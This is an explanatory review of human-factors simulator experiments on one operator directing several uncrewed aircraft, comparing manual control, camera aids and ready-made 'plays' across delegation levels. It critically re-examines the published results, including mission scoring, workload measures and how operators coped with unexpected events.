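# Delegating goals or actions to several uncrewed aircraft: what the simulation experiments found

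## What is the difference between delegating a mission goal and delegating an action?

An uncrewed aircraft (UAV) has no pilot on board. A person at a control station directs it over a data link, and how much that person does by hand depends on the software. An operator with a joystick steers continuously. An autopilot steers the aircraft to waypoints, which are positions the operator marks on a map. More capable software accepts an order such as "watch this road" and works out the flight path and camera movements. From the 2000s on, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, ran simulator experiments in which one person directed several aircraft at once. They varied the delegation level, which is how much work each instruction hands over. It ranges from a single action, such as one waypoint or one turn of a camera, to a whole mission goal.

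Supervisory control means directing automation through instructions and checks instead of steering the vehicle. Draper and van Breda (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO task group's report on the subject, describe the operator's job as making sure the right programmed event starts at the right time and managing unexpected changes to the plan. They expected operators to find it hard to stay alert through long quiet stretches, divide attention among vehicles, cope with clumsy or brittle automation, and judge quickly whether the software's choice suits the mission.

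The wish to put one person in charge of several aircraft began with staffing. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, reported that the uncrewed aircraft then flying over Afghanistan were said to need four to five controllers each, all fully occupied with low-level control, much of it by joystick. They were working on a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that aimed to have one person control five or more combat aircraft in a realistic simulation. One person cannot steer five aircraft by joystick, so with fewer people each instruction has to cover more.

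The model for a larger instruction came from team sports. A quarterback calls a play that everyone on the team has learned beforehand, and the players fit it to the situation without him commanding every movement. In the aircraft experiments, a play is a ready-made command that makes one or more aircraft carry out a whole task, including the flight path and the use of the camera. The operator calls plays and sets their details through an interface called the Playbook.

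### One job at three levels

In a hypothetical but typical job, two aircraft have to watch a stretch of road and the operator has to report any vehicle on it.

To control the aircraft with waypoints and camera movements, the operator selects the first one, places perhaps eight waypoints along the northern half of the road, sets a height and closes the route into a loop. The operator then points the camera at the road, zooms, and points it again each time the aircraft turns. The operator does the same with the second aircraft for the southern half. If a truck appears near the middle, the operator holds one camera on it and redraws a route while the other aircraft flies on unwatched. In the experiments, this condition is usually called manual control, although the autopilot still flies the aircraft.

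An automated function for one aircraft removes most of that work. The operator selects the first aircraft, marks the two ends of its stretch and tells it to follow the road with its camera on the surface, then gives the second aircraft its own order. These two orders replace sixteen waypoints, but the operator still has to divide the road and keep the two aircraft from covering the same ground.

To call a play for both aircraft, the operator specifies only the road. The software divides it between the aircraft, draws both routes and points both cameras. The operator then only has to check that the result makes sense and watch the video.

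| Level | What the operator enters | What the operator still decides | What the software settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints and camera movements | Every waypoint, height and camera angle, one aircraft at a time | Routes, timing, camera view, how the aircraft share the road | How to fly from one point to the next |
| Automated function for one aircraft | The aircraft and its stretch of road | Which aircraft takes which stretch, and when | The route along that stretch and the camera pointing |
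| Play for both aircraft | The road, plus any details worth fixing | Which road, when to start, when to stop | The division of the road, both routes, both cameras |

The number of instructions falls steeply down the table, but the operator's work may not fall as steeply. Operators also need time to check a route that someone else drew, and they may be slower to see what is wrong with it than with one they drew themselves.

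### How a command breaks down into subtasks

A play is made up of a tree of tasks. Christopher Miller, whose company Smart Information Flow Technologies develops the Playbook, describes a play called "Overfly" in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (2005). The play gets an aircraft with a suitable sensor close enough to a target to photograph it. One level down, it consists of getting an aircraft into the air, flying it to the target, photographing the target, and a closing step. Flying to the target breaks down further into "fly to waypoint" commands, repeated as often as the route requires. The operator can give instructions at any level of the tree, by calling "Overfly" and leaving the rest to the planning software, ordering the flight to the target and letting the software find the route, or setting each waypoint.

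Some tasks in such a tree can be done in more than one way. To get an aircraft into the air, for example, the operator can have one take off or requisition one that is already flying. In the larger tree that Miller and colleagues drew for a ground attack, suppressing the enemy's air defences is optional, and including it means choosing one of three methods: artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. An operator who commands the parent task leaves all the choices below it to the software, except those the operator has settled in advance with an explicit condition.

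Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype tool for planning combat missions before take-off, which lets the operator choose how much of the plan to delegate. The operator picks a mission type, such as denying the enemy an airfield, and must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. After that, the operator can press "Finish Plan", and the planning software fills in the rest or reports that no workable plan exists, for instance because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. As few as five selections produce a viable plan for several aircraft. An operator with more time or less trust in the software can instead open the approach phase and specify the aircraft's route and height, and whether they fly in formation or dispersed.

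Designers also choose the lowest level of the tree. Miller and colleagues distinguish the lowest task that a person can or would want to command from the lowest task that the software has to reason about. In one application a person may need to set speeds, while in another the most detailed command is "move to position". Manual control can therefore take much more work in one testbed (the simulator, interface and set of tasks used in an experiment) than in another. If a play beats manual control by a wide margin, part of that margin may come from a poor baseline.

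Calling a play and stating a goal are both high-level delegation, but they require different things of the software. Miller defines a goal as a desired state of the world, to be reached by any available means, and a plan as a series of actions, to be followed whatever the outcome. A play is a plan in this sense. In the road example, the play succeeds once both aircraft fly their stretches with cameras pointing down, even if fog hides the road. Those flights would not meet the goal "report every vehicle on this road", so software given that goal would have to try a lower altitude or report that it cannot comply. Miller's prototype handled plans and "stipulations", his word for actions or intermediate states that the plan must include. He thought it could be extended to goals and to prohibitions such as "do not fly through this valley". The last delegation method on his list is policy, a statement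 of which outcomes matter more than others, for supervisors who cannot foresee the situation well enough to name a goal.

### Abstraction, aggregation and authority

"More automation" can mean at least three things. Miller names them in the same 2005 text, a chapter for a NATO technical report, and explains them using the example of a travel assistant. An assistant who needs to hear only that the boss must be in Los Angeles on Monday works at a higher level of abstraction than one who needs instructions about the website, the flight and the hotel. An assistant who may commit $5,000 of the company's credit has a higher level of aggregation, meaning command of more resources, than one who must ask about anything above $100. An assistant who simply hands over the tickets has a higher level of authority than one who must get every booking approved.

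For aircraft, abstraction is the height in the task tree at which the operator gives the order. Aggregation is how many aircraft, or how much of any other resource, the order puts at the software's disposal. Authority is how far the software may go without asking. Miller divides authority into seven categories:

- full: the software acts and owes no report;
- inform: it acts and reports, and the supervisor cannot override it;
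- override: it acts unless the supervisor steps in;
- approval: it plans, and waits for consent before it acts;
- recommend: it suggests plans, and the supervisor decides which to carry out and who carries it out;
- monitor: the supervisor plans, and the software only comments;
- none: the supervisor has delegated nothing.

Authority can differ between branches of the tree. An operator might let the software choose the route to a target freely but insist on approving the choice of aircraft.

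Older scales mixed these things or left some out. The best known, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, has ten levels, and Miller points out that it describes the automation's authority but not the task it performs. A system that adjusts a camera without asking therefore gets the same level as one that runs a whole mission without asking. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), which set out the theory behind much of the later work, Miller and Parasuraman therefore redefined a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations attached to tasks.

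The scheme helps readers of the experiments spot comparisons that change several things at once. In the road example, moving from the single-aircraft function to the two-aircraft play raises abstraction, because the operator no longer divides the road, and aggregation, because one order now commands two aircraft. If the play also starts without a confirmation step that the simpler function had, authority rises as well. A better score under the play would then show that the combined changes helped, but not which of them was responsible. Miller acknowledges that his Playbooks had varied abstraction and held authority largely constant. The software made a plan within the operator's constraints and submitted it for approval, either before or during execution.

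### Imposing a level and offering a choice of levels

In some delegation studies, the experimenter assigns people a level of delegation, while in others people choose among several levels. The two kinds of study are designed to answer different questions.

Suppose some volunteers get only waypoints, others get only plays, and the rest get both and can switch freely. Comparing the first two groups tests the effect of the level of delegation. Comparing waypoints only with both is harder to interpret, because any gain could come entirely from the plays rather than from the freedom to choose. Only the comparison between plays only and both shows the value of keeping the lower level available. Within the group that had both, comparing time spent on plays with time spent on waypoints is also unreliable, because operators may turn to waypoints precisely when something has gone wrong, which would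 make manual control look worse than it is.

Delegation theory is mainly about the choice between delegating goals and delegating actions. Miller and Parasuraman contrast "adaptable" automation, in which the person changes the level of automation, with "adaptive" automation, in which the system does. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) wrote a design proposal with Parasuraman, *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*. It centres on the operator's freedom to delegate large, coarse tasks or small, precise ones, with more or less explicit instructions, as the situation demands. As evidence they cite the 2005 RoboFlag experiments, an earlier laboratory test of plays with a team of robots playing capture the flag. They claim only that these experiments partially validated the idea on a relatively simple task.

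Designers still use the same contrast. For *Designing by Degree*, a recent framework applied to a naval uncrewed surface vessel, experts assessed one design that delegated tasks throughout, one that delegated goals throughout, and one that mixed levels across the stages of a decision. They judged the mixed design the best match to operational, regulatory and technological realities. This is their opinion of the designs, and mission scores could differ.

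### What delegation theory predicts

Miller predicts that the more authority a supervisor delegates, the more the supervisor's workload falls, though the authority need not be complete. Delegating a task higher in the task tree also generally saves the operator effort. In the abstract of their paper, Miller and Parasuraman make a more careful claim about flexible delegation as a whole. They expect it to improve system performance while keeping workload manageable and more balanced, and to improve situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on.

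For delegation to save effort, Miller says, the automation must be able to plan and execute at the level at which it receives the order. A supervisor who doubts that it can should either keep the task or give more explicit instructions and watch more closely, which takes some of the effort that delegation was meant to save. A play that handles ordinary roads well may be useless at a bridge that has just collapsed, and an operator who has only plays then has no good option.

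Whenever a decision is left to the software, the aircraft may also do something the operator did not expect. Freedy and colleagues warn that if automation changes how it works without the user's approval or knowledge, the drawbacks of an unpredictable system may outweigh the benefits. They propose letting the operator decide when to hand work over. The operator then knows that a play is running, but may still not know which route the aircraft will take.

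Together, these claims imply that delegating more should reduce the work of giving instructions but increase uncertainty about what the aircraft will do. The more competent the software is for the situation, the more worthwhile this tradeoff should be. Being free to delegate at a lower level should matter most where the software is not competent. This flexibility also gives the operator the task of choosing a level, and Freedy and colleagues name unbalanced workload and long switching times as possible drawbacks that need testing.

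The theory predicts the direction of effects but not their size. It is also hard to refute, because if plays don't help, the failure can be blamed on automation that wasn't competent enough. Experimenters can rule out that excuse only by setting the automation's competence in advance. For example, they can include events they know the plays handle badly and predict that the advantage of using plays will shrink there. Some of the experiments did this.

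### How the experiments measure the result

Accuracy is the share of responses that are correct, such as targets identified correctly out of all targets shown. Careful studies count false alarms separately, because an operator who reports every shape on the road as a truck will miss no trucks but raise many false alarms. Reaction time is the time between an event appearing and the operator responding. It normally includes only events the operator responded to, so a group that misses the difficult ones can look fast.

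A composite mission score adds up points for several tasks, weighted by priority. The score makes it easy to rank conditions but hard to explain why they differ. If watching the road counts three times as much as photographing buildings, a condition that improves road watching but harms photography can still score higher overall, and a different weighting could reverse the result.

Workload has no single yardstick. The usual one is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which operators rate their own workload after a mission on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Each rating runs from 0 to 100, and on the performance scale a high number means that the operator felt he or she did badly. In the original procedure the operator also goes through all fifteen possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the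 workload. A scale's weight *w* is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5, and with *r* for the rating the overall score is

overall workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, which can differ a lot from the weighted score. Suppose an operator rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, performance 40, frustration 30 and physical demand 10, with respective weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is 970/15, or about 65, while the plain average is about 48. Scores from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both were calculated the same way, and even then they measure only how loaded people felt.

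A secondary task measures workload indirectly. The operator gets a lower-priority job, such as answering chat messages, and the experimenter treats quick and correct answers as a sign of spare attention. This works as long as operators put the aircraft first. An operator who finds the chat more interesting and stops watching the road will appear to have spare attention.

Utilisation is the share of mission time in which the operator is busy with a task. An operator who is busy for 18 minutes of a 30-minute mission has a utilisation of 60 per cent. Busy time is hard to measure because software can log clicks and which windows are open, but an operator studying a video feed may be working hard without leaving any trace in the log. Plays replace clicking with watching, so utilisation based on logged actions can fall further than the operator's effort does.

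## Did whole-task commands improve missions over controlling each aircraft by hand?

The most direct test gives people the same kind of mission with and without plays and compares what they get done. Two such experiments used MUSIM, the US Army's Multiple UAV Simulator. Lisa Fern and Jay Shively presented one in 2009, and NASA published the other, by a larger American and Israeli team, in 2018. Operators with plays did best in both, but in the 2018 experiment their overall mission score was not reliably higher than under manual control.

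### A mission in MUSIM

In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), the operator sits at one 30-inch screen. The left half has an overhead map, a chat window and a panel of menus, and the right half shows video. The largest video window shows video from the camera the operator is steering, and smaller windows show video from the other aircraft. The operator places and drags waypoints on the map with a mouse. A separate hand controller pans, tilts and zooms the selected camera and has buttons for marking a vehicle, tracking it, aiming a laser and firing.

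For the 2018 experiment, the team linked two such stations so that two operators could share a pool of aircraft. One operator watched a building entrance in a dense downtown area, and the other watched a stretch of suburban road. Both had the same four jobs, in order of priority: fire on high-value targets, track military vehicles, mark civilian vehicles and answer chat messages.

With two aircraft and no plays, the downtown operator sets a point for each aircraft to circle and aims both cameras at the entrance. When a car drives out, the operator centres a camera on it and presses a button to mark it with a yellow dot, which completes that task. When a camouflaged humvee comes out, the operator centres a camera on it and presses the tracking button. The camera stays locked on the humvee as it drives away, leaving only one camera on the entrance. If the humvee stops, the operator can ignore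 it. If a gun appears in its truck bed, it becomes a high-value target, and the operator must find it with a second aircraft's camera to confirm what it is. The operator then puts the laser on standby in a menu, aims it, puts a missile on standby in a menu, and fires. Meanwhile, cars keep leaving the building, and someone in the chat window asks how many targets the team has tracked.

An operator who is short of aircraft can ask their partner for one, and the partner must approve the request. Both can see every camera picture, but only one of them controls each aircraft at a time. The researchers told participants to hand over an aircraft when their partner needed it for a higher-priority job. Each eight-minute mission included 30 civilian vehicles, six to eight military vehicles and six chat messages. Two to four of the military vehicles turned into high-value targets. Each pair faced about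 one new event every eleven seconds.

The simulator fixed the speed and height of every aircraft in all conditions, so manual control only meant placing waypoints and steering cameras. This was fairly light work, so using plays could save less of it.

### The 2009 comparison of three levels

Fern and Shively's 2009 paper, *A Comparison of Varying Levels of Automation on the Supervisory Control of Multiple UASs*, reported an earlier MUSIM experiment. This report relies on brief later accounts for the results. Fern and colleagues list the experiment in their introduction among the studies in which plays improved mission performance and workload compared with manual control or with automation of one aircraft at a time. Shively and Sadler's 2020 workshop slides, *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, summarise a "Levels of Automation Simulation" that appears to be the same experiment, though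 they cite no paper for it.

The slides show how the three levels differed when the operator had to fire on a target:

| Level | Steps the operator carried out |
|---|---|
| Tools | Arm the laser, aim it at the target, send the coordinates to the armed aircraft, switch to that aircraft, arm the missile, fire |
| Scripts | Select the "Lase" script, switch aircraft, arm the weapons, fire |
| Plays | Select the "Prosecute Target" play, fire |

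A script combines the laser steps, but the operator still has to switch aircraft and arm the weapon. The play covers every step up to the shot. Shively and Sadler report that operators with plays found and fired on targets faster, had a higher percentage of correct hits on a secondary task, and rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX.

All three measures favour plays, a better result for plays than in the other experiment. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because the slides do not give the number of participants, report any statistical test or describe the secondary task. The axis of the workload chart ends at 5 instead of the usual 100, so its values cannot be compared with scores from other experiments. It is also unsurprising that people finish a two-step procedure sooner than a six-step one. A more interesting question is whether the time they save improves the mission,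 and the 2018 experiment has data on that.

### Six pairs and three ways of controlling the aircraft

Fern and colleagues compared manual control (their "Manual" mode) with two kinds of help. One was "Tools", a set of camera aids added to manual control. The earlier experiment used the same name for its step-by-step level.

The Tools mode added three aids. "Line of sight" drew lines in the video windows to show where every aircraft's camera was pointing. An extension, "castling", showed which aircraft would have a usable view of the spot at the centre of a window if the operator turned their cameras there. "Maintain" adjusted the zoom so that the picture covered the same patch of ground as the aircraft moved closer or farther away. "Coupling" tied two or more cameras to one point, so that moving one camera moved them all.

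The Playbook mode added three plays. "Surveillance" sent one or more aircraft to circle near chosen points with their cameras already aimed. "Route Recon" drew a flight path around a road, starting from the aircraft's current positions, and swept the cameras along it. "Prosecute Target" locked the cameras of the assigned aircraft on a selected target and put a laser and a missile on standby. The operator still had to aim the laser and fire. Participants could name the aircraft for a play or let the software pick from those under their control.

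Only the plays controlled flight and cameras together. None of them spotted vehicles, told a humvee from a van or decided to shoot, and operators with plays still had to centre a camera on a car by hand to mark it. The experiment therefore compared manual control with and without plays. No group had plays alone, so the experiment didn't test the value of being able to drop back to a lower level of control. Fern and colleagues don't report how often participants called a play.

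They predicted that plays and the camera aids would both beat manual control. They expected plays to help on the jobs they suited, and the camera aids to help throughout a mission.

The participants were twelve men aged 19 to 25, in six pairs of friends or co-workers. All played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown, served in the military or operated an uncrewed aircraft. Each man first practised alone for twelve minutes with four aircraft. Each pair then had a half-hour briefing and four twelve-minute training missions, and repeated any mission in which they scored below 50 per cent. Before each mode they had another briefing and two practice runs.

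Participants had practised the basic interface for about an hour before they first used the camera aids or the plays. They had only two runs to learn the three aids or three plays, and this difference in practice probably favoured Manual.

Each pair flew all three modes with three aircraft and with five, and flew each combination twice, with the partners swapping areas. That made twelve missions per pair, 72 missions in all and 144 individual records. The team rotated the order of the modes between pairs, so practice should not have favoured any one mode. The twelve missions used only six scenarios, so each pair must have met some of them again. Participants could have remembered a few events, although they would have had to recall them during a busy mission.

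### What a point was worth

Participants saw the payoffs behind the composite mission score during training and had them in view at their stations. The table applies the payoffs to a scenario with three high-value targets, seven military vehicles, 30 civilian vehicles and six chat messages. The last two columns show a made-up example of a fairly ordinary performance.

| Job | Events | Points for a success | Points lost | Maximum | Example | Example score |
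|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on a high-value target | 3 | 50 | 100 for each wrong vehicle fired on | 150 | 2 hit, no wrong shots | 100 |
| Track a military vehicle | 7 | 20 | 10 for each miss | 140 | 4 tracked, 3 missed | 50 |
| Mark a civilian vehicle | 30 | 5 | 2 for each miss | 150 | 20 marked, 10 missed | 80 |
| Answer a chat message | 6 | 10 | 5 for each miss | 60 | 4 answered, 2 missed | 30 |
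| Total | | | | 500 | | 260 |

The example operator scores 260 out of 500, or 52 per cent. If *h* is the number of high-value targets correctly fired on, *w* the number of wrong vehicles fired on, *t* the military vehicles tracked, *c* the civilians marked and *m* the messages answered, the score for this scenario is

score = 50*h* − 100*w* + 30*t* + 7*c* + 15*m* − 160

The 160 comes from the penalties for missing everything, so an operator who does nothing scores −32 per cent. Tracking a vehicle is worth 30 points here rather than 20 because it also avoids the penalty for missing that vehicle.

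One wrong shot lowers the example operator's score from 260 to 160 points, or from 52 to 32 per cent. Making up the loss would take two more high-value targets, but only one is left, or fifteen more civilian vehicles, but only ten are left. Missing a high-value target only means not gaining its 50 points. An operator who is unsure about a vehicle should therefore fire only if the chance of being right is better than two in three, because at exactly two in three the possible gain of 50 points and loss of 100 average out to zero.

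An operator who fires 33 seconds after a gun appears gets the same 50 points as one who takes 65 seconds. Firing sooner raises the score only if the operator uses the time saved for another car or message, or if the target would otherwise have got away.

Under this scoring, wrong shots are penalized far more heavily than anything else in the mission, yet Fern and colleagues do not report how many there were in each mode. Their accuracy figure counts only correct hits on high-value targets, so it cannot rule out the possibility that readying a laser and a missile in one play makes hasty shots more common.

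### Results for each job

| Measure | Manual | Tools | Playbook | Reliable difference between modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-value targets correctly fired on | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% | Tools lower than the other two |
| Time to fire, downtown | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s | Manual slower than the other two |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% | Playbook higher than the other two |
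| Chat messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% | Manual higher than the other two |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s | Playbook faster than the other two |
| Composite mission score | .616 | .475 | .662 | Tools lower than the other two |

Mode made no detectable difference to tracking, so the table leaves it out. Participants tracked 59 per cent of the military vehicles on average. NASA-TLX workload ratings showed no difference either, averaging about half of the scale in every mode, with three aircraft or five, downtown or on the road.

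The clearest gain from plays was downtown, where they cut the time to fire by almost half. On the suburban road the modes did not differ. Fern and colleagues attribute this to the search for the vehicle with the second camera, which is hard among tall buildings and other traffic but easy on an open road. The Tools result supports this explanation. Participants with camera aids still had to go through the weapons menus by hand, yet they were as fast as participants with plays, so the menus can't have been the main cause of the delay. A quick way to point a second camera at a spot the first was already watching seems to have helped, and an operator can have that without delegating the whole task.

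These times cover only completed engagements, and the statistics suggest that only about half of the 144 records include one. Participants with camera aids hit barely a third of their targets, so their average time may make them look faster than they were. The comparison between Manual and Playbook is more reliable because their hit rates were similar.

The gain in marking civilian vehicles is modest. Each mission had 30 cars, so the difference of eight percentage points between Playbook and Manual is between two and three cars. Fern and colleagues regard marking as a secondary task and suggest that operators marked more cars with Playbook because they had attention to spare, even though the workload ratings did not change.

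The chat results were mixed. Participants answered messages about five seconds faster with plays than under manual control, but they answered about one fewer every two missions. Fern and colleagues suggest that manual control forces operators to look all over the screen, so they notice the chat window, while in the other modes they keep their eyes on the video. They call this tunnelling and think it might fade with practice. Participants may have answered faster with plays simply because they replied to the messages they happened to notice early.

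The composite score also rose, from .552 to .617, when the pool had five aircraft instead of three, mostly because participants marked more civilian vehicles. The increase was about the same in every mode, so plays did not become noticeably more valuable with the larger fleet, even though they are meant to spare the operator from commanding each aircraft separately. But two people shared the pool, so each had an average of only 1.5 or 2.5 aircraft, which is not much to coordinate. An experiment with one person and five aircraft would have been a stronger test of whether plays help more as the fleet grows.

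### Was Playbook better overall?

Fern and colleagues write in their summary that Playbook showed "better performance overall", with higher accuracy rates and a higher composite score than both other modes. The results support this well for the comparison with Tools, but the claim needs a good deal of qualification for the comparison with Manual.

Playbook had the highest composite score, .662 against .616, but according to the results section the two were not statistically different. The gap of 4.6 percentage points equals 23 points in the 500-point scenario, less than the value of one more tracked humvee. The extra civilian vehicles marked under Playbook would add about 17 points, and the unanswered messages would subtract up to nine.

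The experiment was also too small to rule out a worthwhile improvement in the score from plays. The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points for the difference between Playbook and Manual, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 12.

Plays were reliably more accurate than manual control on one of the four jobs, marking civilian vehicles. The difference for high-value targets, 60.4 to 56.2 per cent, was far too small to be meaningful with so few targets. Plays and manual control did not differ on tracking or on the correctness of chat answers.

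Some of the evidence for plays is weaker than it looks because the team compared the modes on eleven measures. A result usually counts if chance alone would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. At that threshold, about half of such sets of eleven comparisons would contain a false positive if the modes were identical and the measures independent. A strict correction lowers the threshold to about 0.5 per cent. The faster firing downtown and the poor showing of Tools still pass easily. Playbook's advantages in marking cars (about 2 per cent) and in answering time (about 3 per cent) do not, and neither does Manual's lead in messages answered (about 1 per cent).

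Fern and colleagues point out that the composite ignores speed and argue that Playbook's advantage would be larger if speed were included. This is fair for downtown engagements. With one or two high-value targets downtown per mission, an operator with plays would finish firing half a minute to a minute sooner out of eight minutes. But plays saved no time in engagements on the road, and they did not make participants reliably faster at tracking vehicles or marking civilians in either area. Armed trucks did nothing in this simulation, but how much half a minute matters depends on what one can do in that time.

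Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The discussion gives Playbook's accuracy against high-value targets as 56 per cent, but the results give 60.4 per cent for Playbook and 56.2 per cent for Manual. The discussion probably repeats the Manual figure by mistake, which understates Playbook's accuracy. The discussion also reports that using five aircraft improved the marking of civilians most on the road. In the results, the improvement was greatest downtown, where accuracy rose from 47 to 60 per cent, compared with a rise from 62 to 70 per cent on the road.

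The published composite scores are higher than the published success rates imply. Applying the payoff formula to those rates gives about 49 per cent for Playbook, 46 for Manual and 37 for Tools, but the published scores are 66, 62 and 48 per cent. This calculation assumes tracking at 59 per cent for every mode, counts all answered messages as correct and includes no wrong shots. Changing the number of targets in a scenario barely affects the results, and including wrong shots would widen the gap. Some records may have dropped out of the composite analysis, or the software may have applied the penalties differently from the description. The modes rank in the same order either way, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

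### Why the camera aids did worse than no aids

The low scores under Tools are the strangest result of the experiment. The aids were optional, so a participant who ignored all three still had everything available under Manual. Yet the share of high-value targets correctly fired on fell from 56 per cent under Manual to 32 per cent under Tools.

Fern and colleagues attribute this to a lack of obvious purpose. A participant who had to watch a road could see at once what a play called Route Recon was for. Castling shows an operator which aircraft could see a certain spot, and the operator must then work out whether that matters at the moment, choose an aircraft and turn its camera. They suspect that exploring the aids took participants' attention away from the mission. Some of the same researchers had found earlier that such aids help less when their use is not immediately clear and when people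 need time to develop a strategy for them.

The explanation is consistent with the short practice and with the origin of the aids, which the Israeli members of the team had developed and tested with experienced operators. Someone who already knows when a second view is needed may benefit a lot from a display that shows where to find one.

The way camera coupling works is another possible cause. Coupling two cameras brings both onto one target quickly, which would explain the fast engagements downtown, but neither can watch anything else while they are coupled. An operator who forgets to separate them can watch only one target with two cameras. This is a guess, since there are no published figures on how long participants kept cameras coupled.

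The participants' opinions do not settle the question, because the paper's accounts of them conflict. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the aids and the plays equally useful for the mission, at 6.75 each, and about equally easy to use. In the discussion, however, Fern and colleagues write that participants found the aids less useful than the plays, gave castling and Maintain low marks, and in many cases felt that the aids had made firing on targets harder. At least one participant liked Maintain because it helped him guard his building while he followed a target elsewhere.

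The Tools result matters for delegation because it involves two different ways of helping an operator. The camera aids gave operators more information and options but left them to decide where to send each aircraft, while the plays made some of those decisions for them. Novices under time pressure did better with the plays. The two packages also differed in many other ways, so this result is not enough to conclude that delegation always works better than information.

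### How far twelve volunteers can carry the result

The 144 records come from only twelve people. The statistical model allowed for some participants being better than others in general but, as the team describes it, not for some gaining more from plays than others. If two or three took to plays at once and the rest hardly used them, the average gain would depend heavily on who happened to volunteer, even with twelve missions per pair.

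The partners' scores are not independent either. They flew the same missions and drew on the same aircraft, so when one borrowed an aircraft, the other had to do without it. For some purposes, the experiment has a sample of six. Both problems mean the uncertainty is probably larger than the published standard errors suggest, and larger than the range of −3 to +12 points for the composite.

The choice of volunteers may have affected the comparison as well as its precision. Fern and colleagues recruited gamers because earlier research had linked gaming to skill at this kind of task. Gamers are used to controllers and crowded screens, so they should cope well with manual control, which would shrink the benefit of plays. The volunteers were also friends and co-workers, chosen because the mission depended on teamwork, and Fern and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity may change how partners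 share out the work. Strangers might have been slower to hand over an aircraft, and perhaps would have benefited more from software that made good use of the aircraft they already had.

The plays were tested in close to ideal conditions. Operators had to watch an entrance, watch a road and fire on a target, and the Playbook contained one play for each task. Fern and colleagues attribute the benefit to this match. They warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit a mission whose tasks change often, and that operators in such a mission would need an easy way to modify a play. These missions never required modifying a play, because the team included no poor-fit events, which are events that no available play handles well.

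## What happened when an unexpected event fitted none of the ready-made commands?

In the 2018 experiment, the operators always had a play for the job in hand. Delegation faces a harder test when no play fits, because the operator must notice this, stop the play that is running and take over by hand. An operator who has placed every waypoint for an hour knows where each aircraft is going and why, whereas one who has called plays has mostly watched the software fly. Human-factors researchers sometimes compare this to a taller tree falling harder, because the more the automation normally does, the worse the operator may cope when it cannot handle an event.

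An operator can go wrong in two ways. Suppose two aircraft are watching a road when a bridge on it collapses and the traffic turns off along a farm track. The play keeps both cameras sweeping the empty road, as designed, and an operator who trusts it may not notice that the traffic has gone. Another operator may notice and call the same play for the farm track because that is the command at hand, even though trees cover the track and the cameras will see almost nothing. These are errors of omission and commission, respectively, and a remedy for one may do little for the other. A display that flags an empty road, for example, would help only the first operator.

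### One surprise for operators with three aircraft

Shaw, Emfield and colleagues tested this worry in *Evaluating the Benefits and Potential Costs of Automation Delegation for Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2010). Each participant controlled three aircraft in MUSIM, the simulator that the 2018 team also used. The experiment compared three levels of command abstraction and two levels of workload. It also included one unexpected event that participants could handle only by manual control.

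The operators with the most abstract commands responded fastest, the opposite of what would be expected if plays made people slow to step in. Overall performance was also best when the highest level was available and the operator could still revert to manual control. These findings come from a summary that ranks the conditions but does not give the sample size or the size of the differences, so the fastest group's lead could have been two seconds or thirty.

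Plays might speed up a response that has to be made by hand partly because operators under manual control were probably not very attentive to begin with. Fern and colleagues cite earlier studies in which operators controlling two to four aircraft had trouble processing information from three or more separate sources and left some of their aircraft underused. Shaw's operators had three aircraft. An operator busy redrawing a route for the second can easily miss what the third one's camera is showing. Manual control therefore does not guarantee that the operator is watching, though the worry about plays tends to assume it does.

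Plays can also keep the other aircraft on their tasks while the operator deals with the surprise. If the event requires steering one of three aircraft by hand for a minute, an operator without plays has to either neglect the other two or keep breaking off to tend them, which lengthens the response. In that case, plays would have made it easier for operators to handle the event without making them better at noticing it.

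A single response time cannot separate these explanations, because it adds up at least three intervals:

response time = time to notice + time to decide what to do + time to do it

In an invented example, an operator under manual control takes 20 seconds to notice an event, 5 to decide what to do and 15 to act. An operator with plays takes 10 seconds to notice it, 10 to work out that no play fits and 15 to act. The second operator is faster overall, at 35 seconds against 40, but takes twice as long to decide, which is the delay that worries critics of plays. Announcing the event in a chat message would remove most of the noticing time and show that delay more clearly. An event that appeared only in a small video window would mainly test whether the operator was looking.

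### What the freedom to revert contributes

In Shaw's experiment, the operators who did best had both the plays and the manual controls, and handling the event required the manual controls. An operator with only the plays could not have handled it, however alert. The result is therefore not evidence that high-level delegation copes better with surprises. An event of this kind can test how well people switch from plays to manual control, but it cannot show whether they need that ability.

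Testing that would require an event that the plays can only partly handle. In the farm-track example, an operator with only plays could send both aircraft to circle over gaps in the trees and catch some of the traffic, while one who could also place waypoints might follow the track more closely. The RoboFlag experiments, in which robots played capture the flag, had the right groups for this comparison. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) describes how participants supervised up to eight robots using plays, waypoints or both.

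An operator who has both plays and manual control must also judge whether a play is failing or merely slow, and whether adjusting it would take longer than starting again by hand. Shaw's result is encouraging because participants still did better overall, despite any time they lost making this choice. But the choice was probably easier than many. When an event can be handled only by hand, there is a right answer, and an operator who tries a play quickly finds out that it doesn't work. Operators are more likely to be tempted into using the wrong play when it partly works.

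### How much can one event show?

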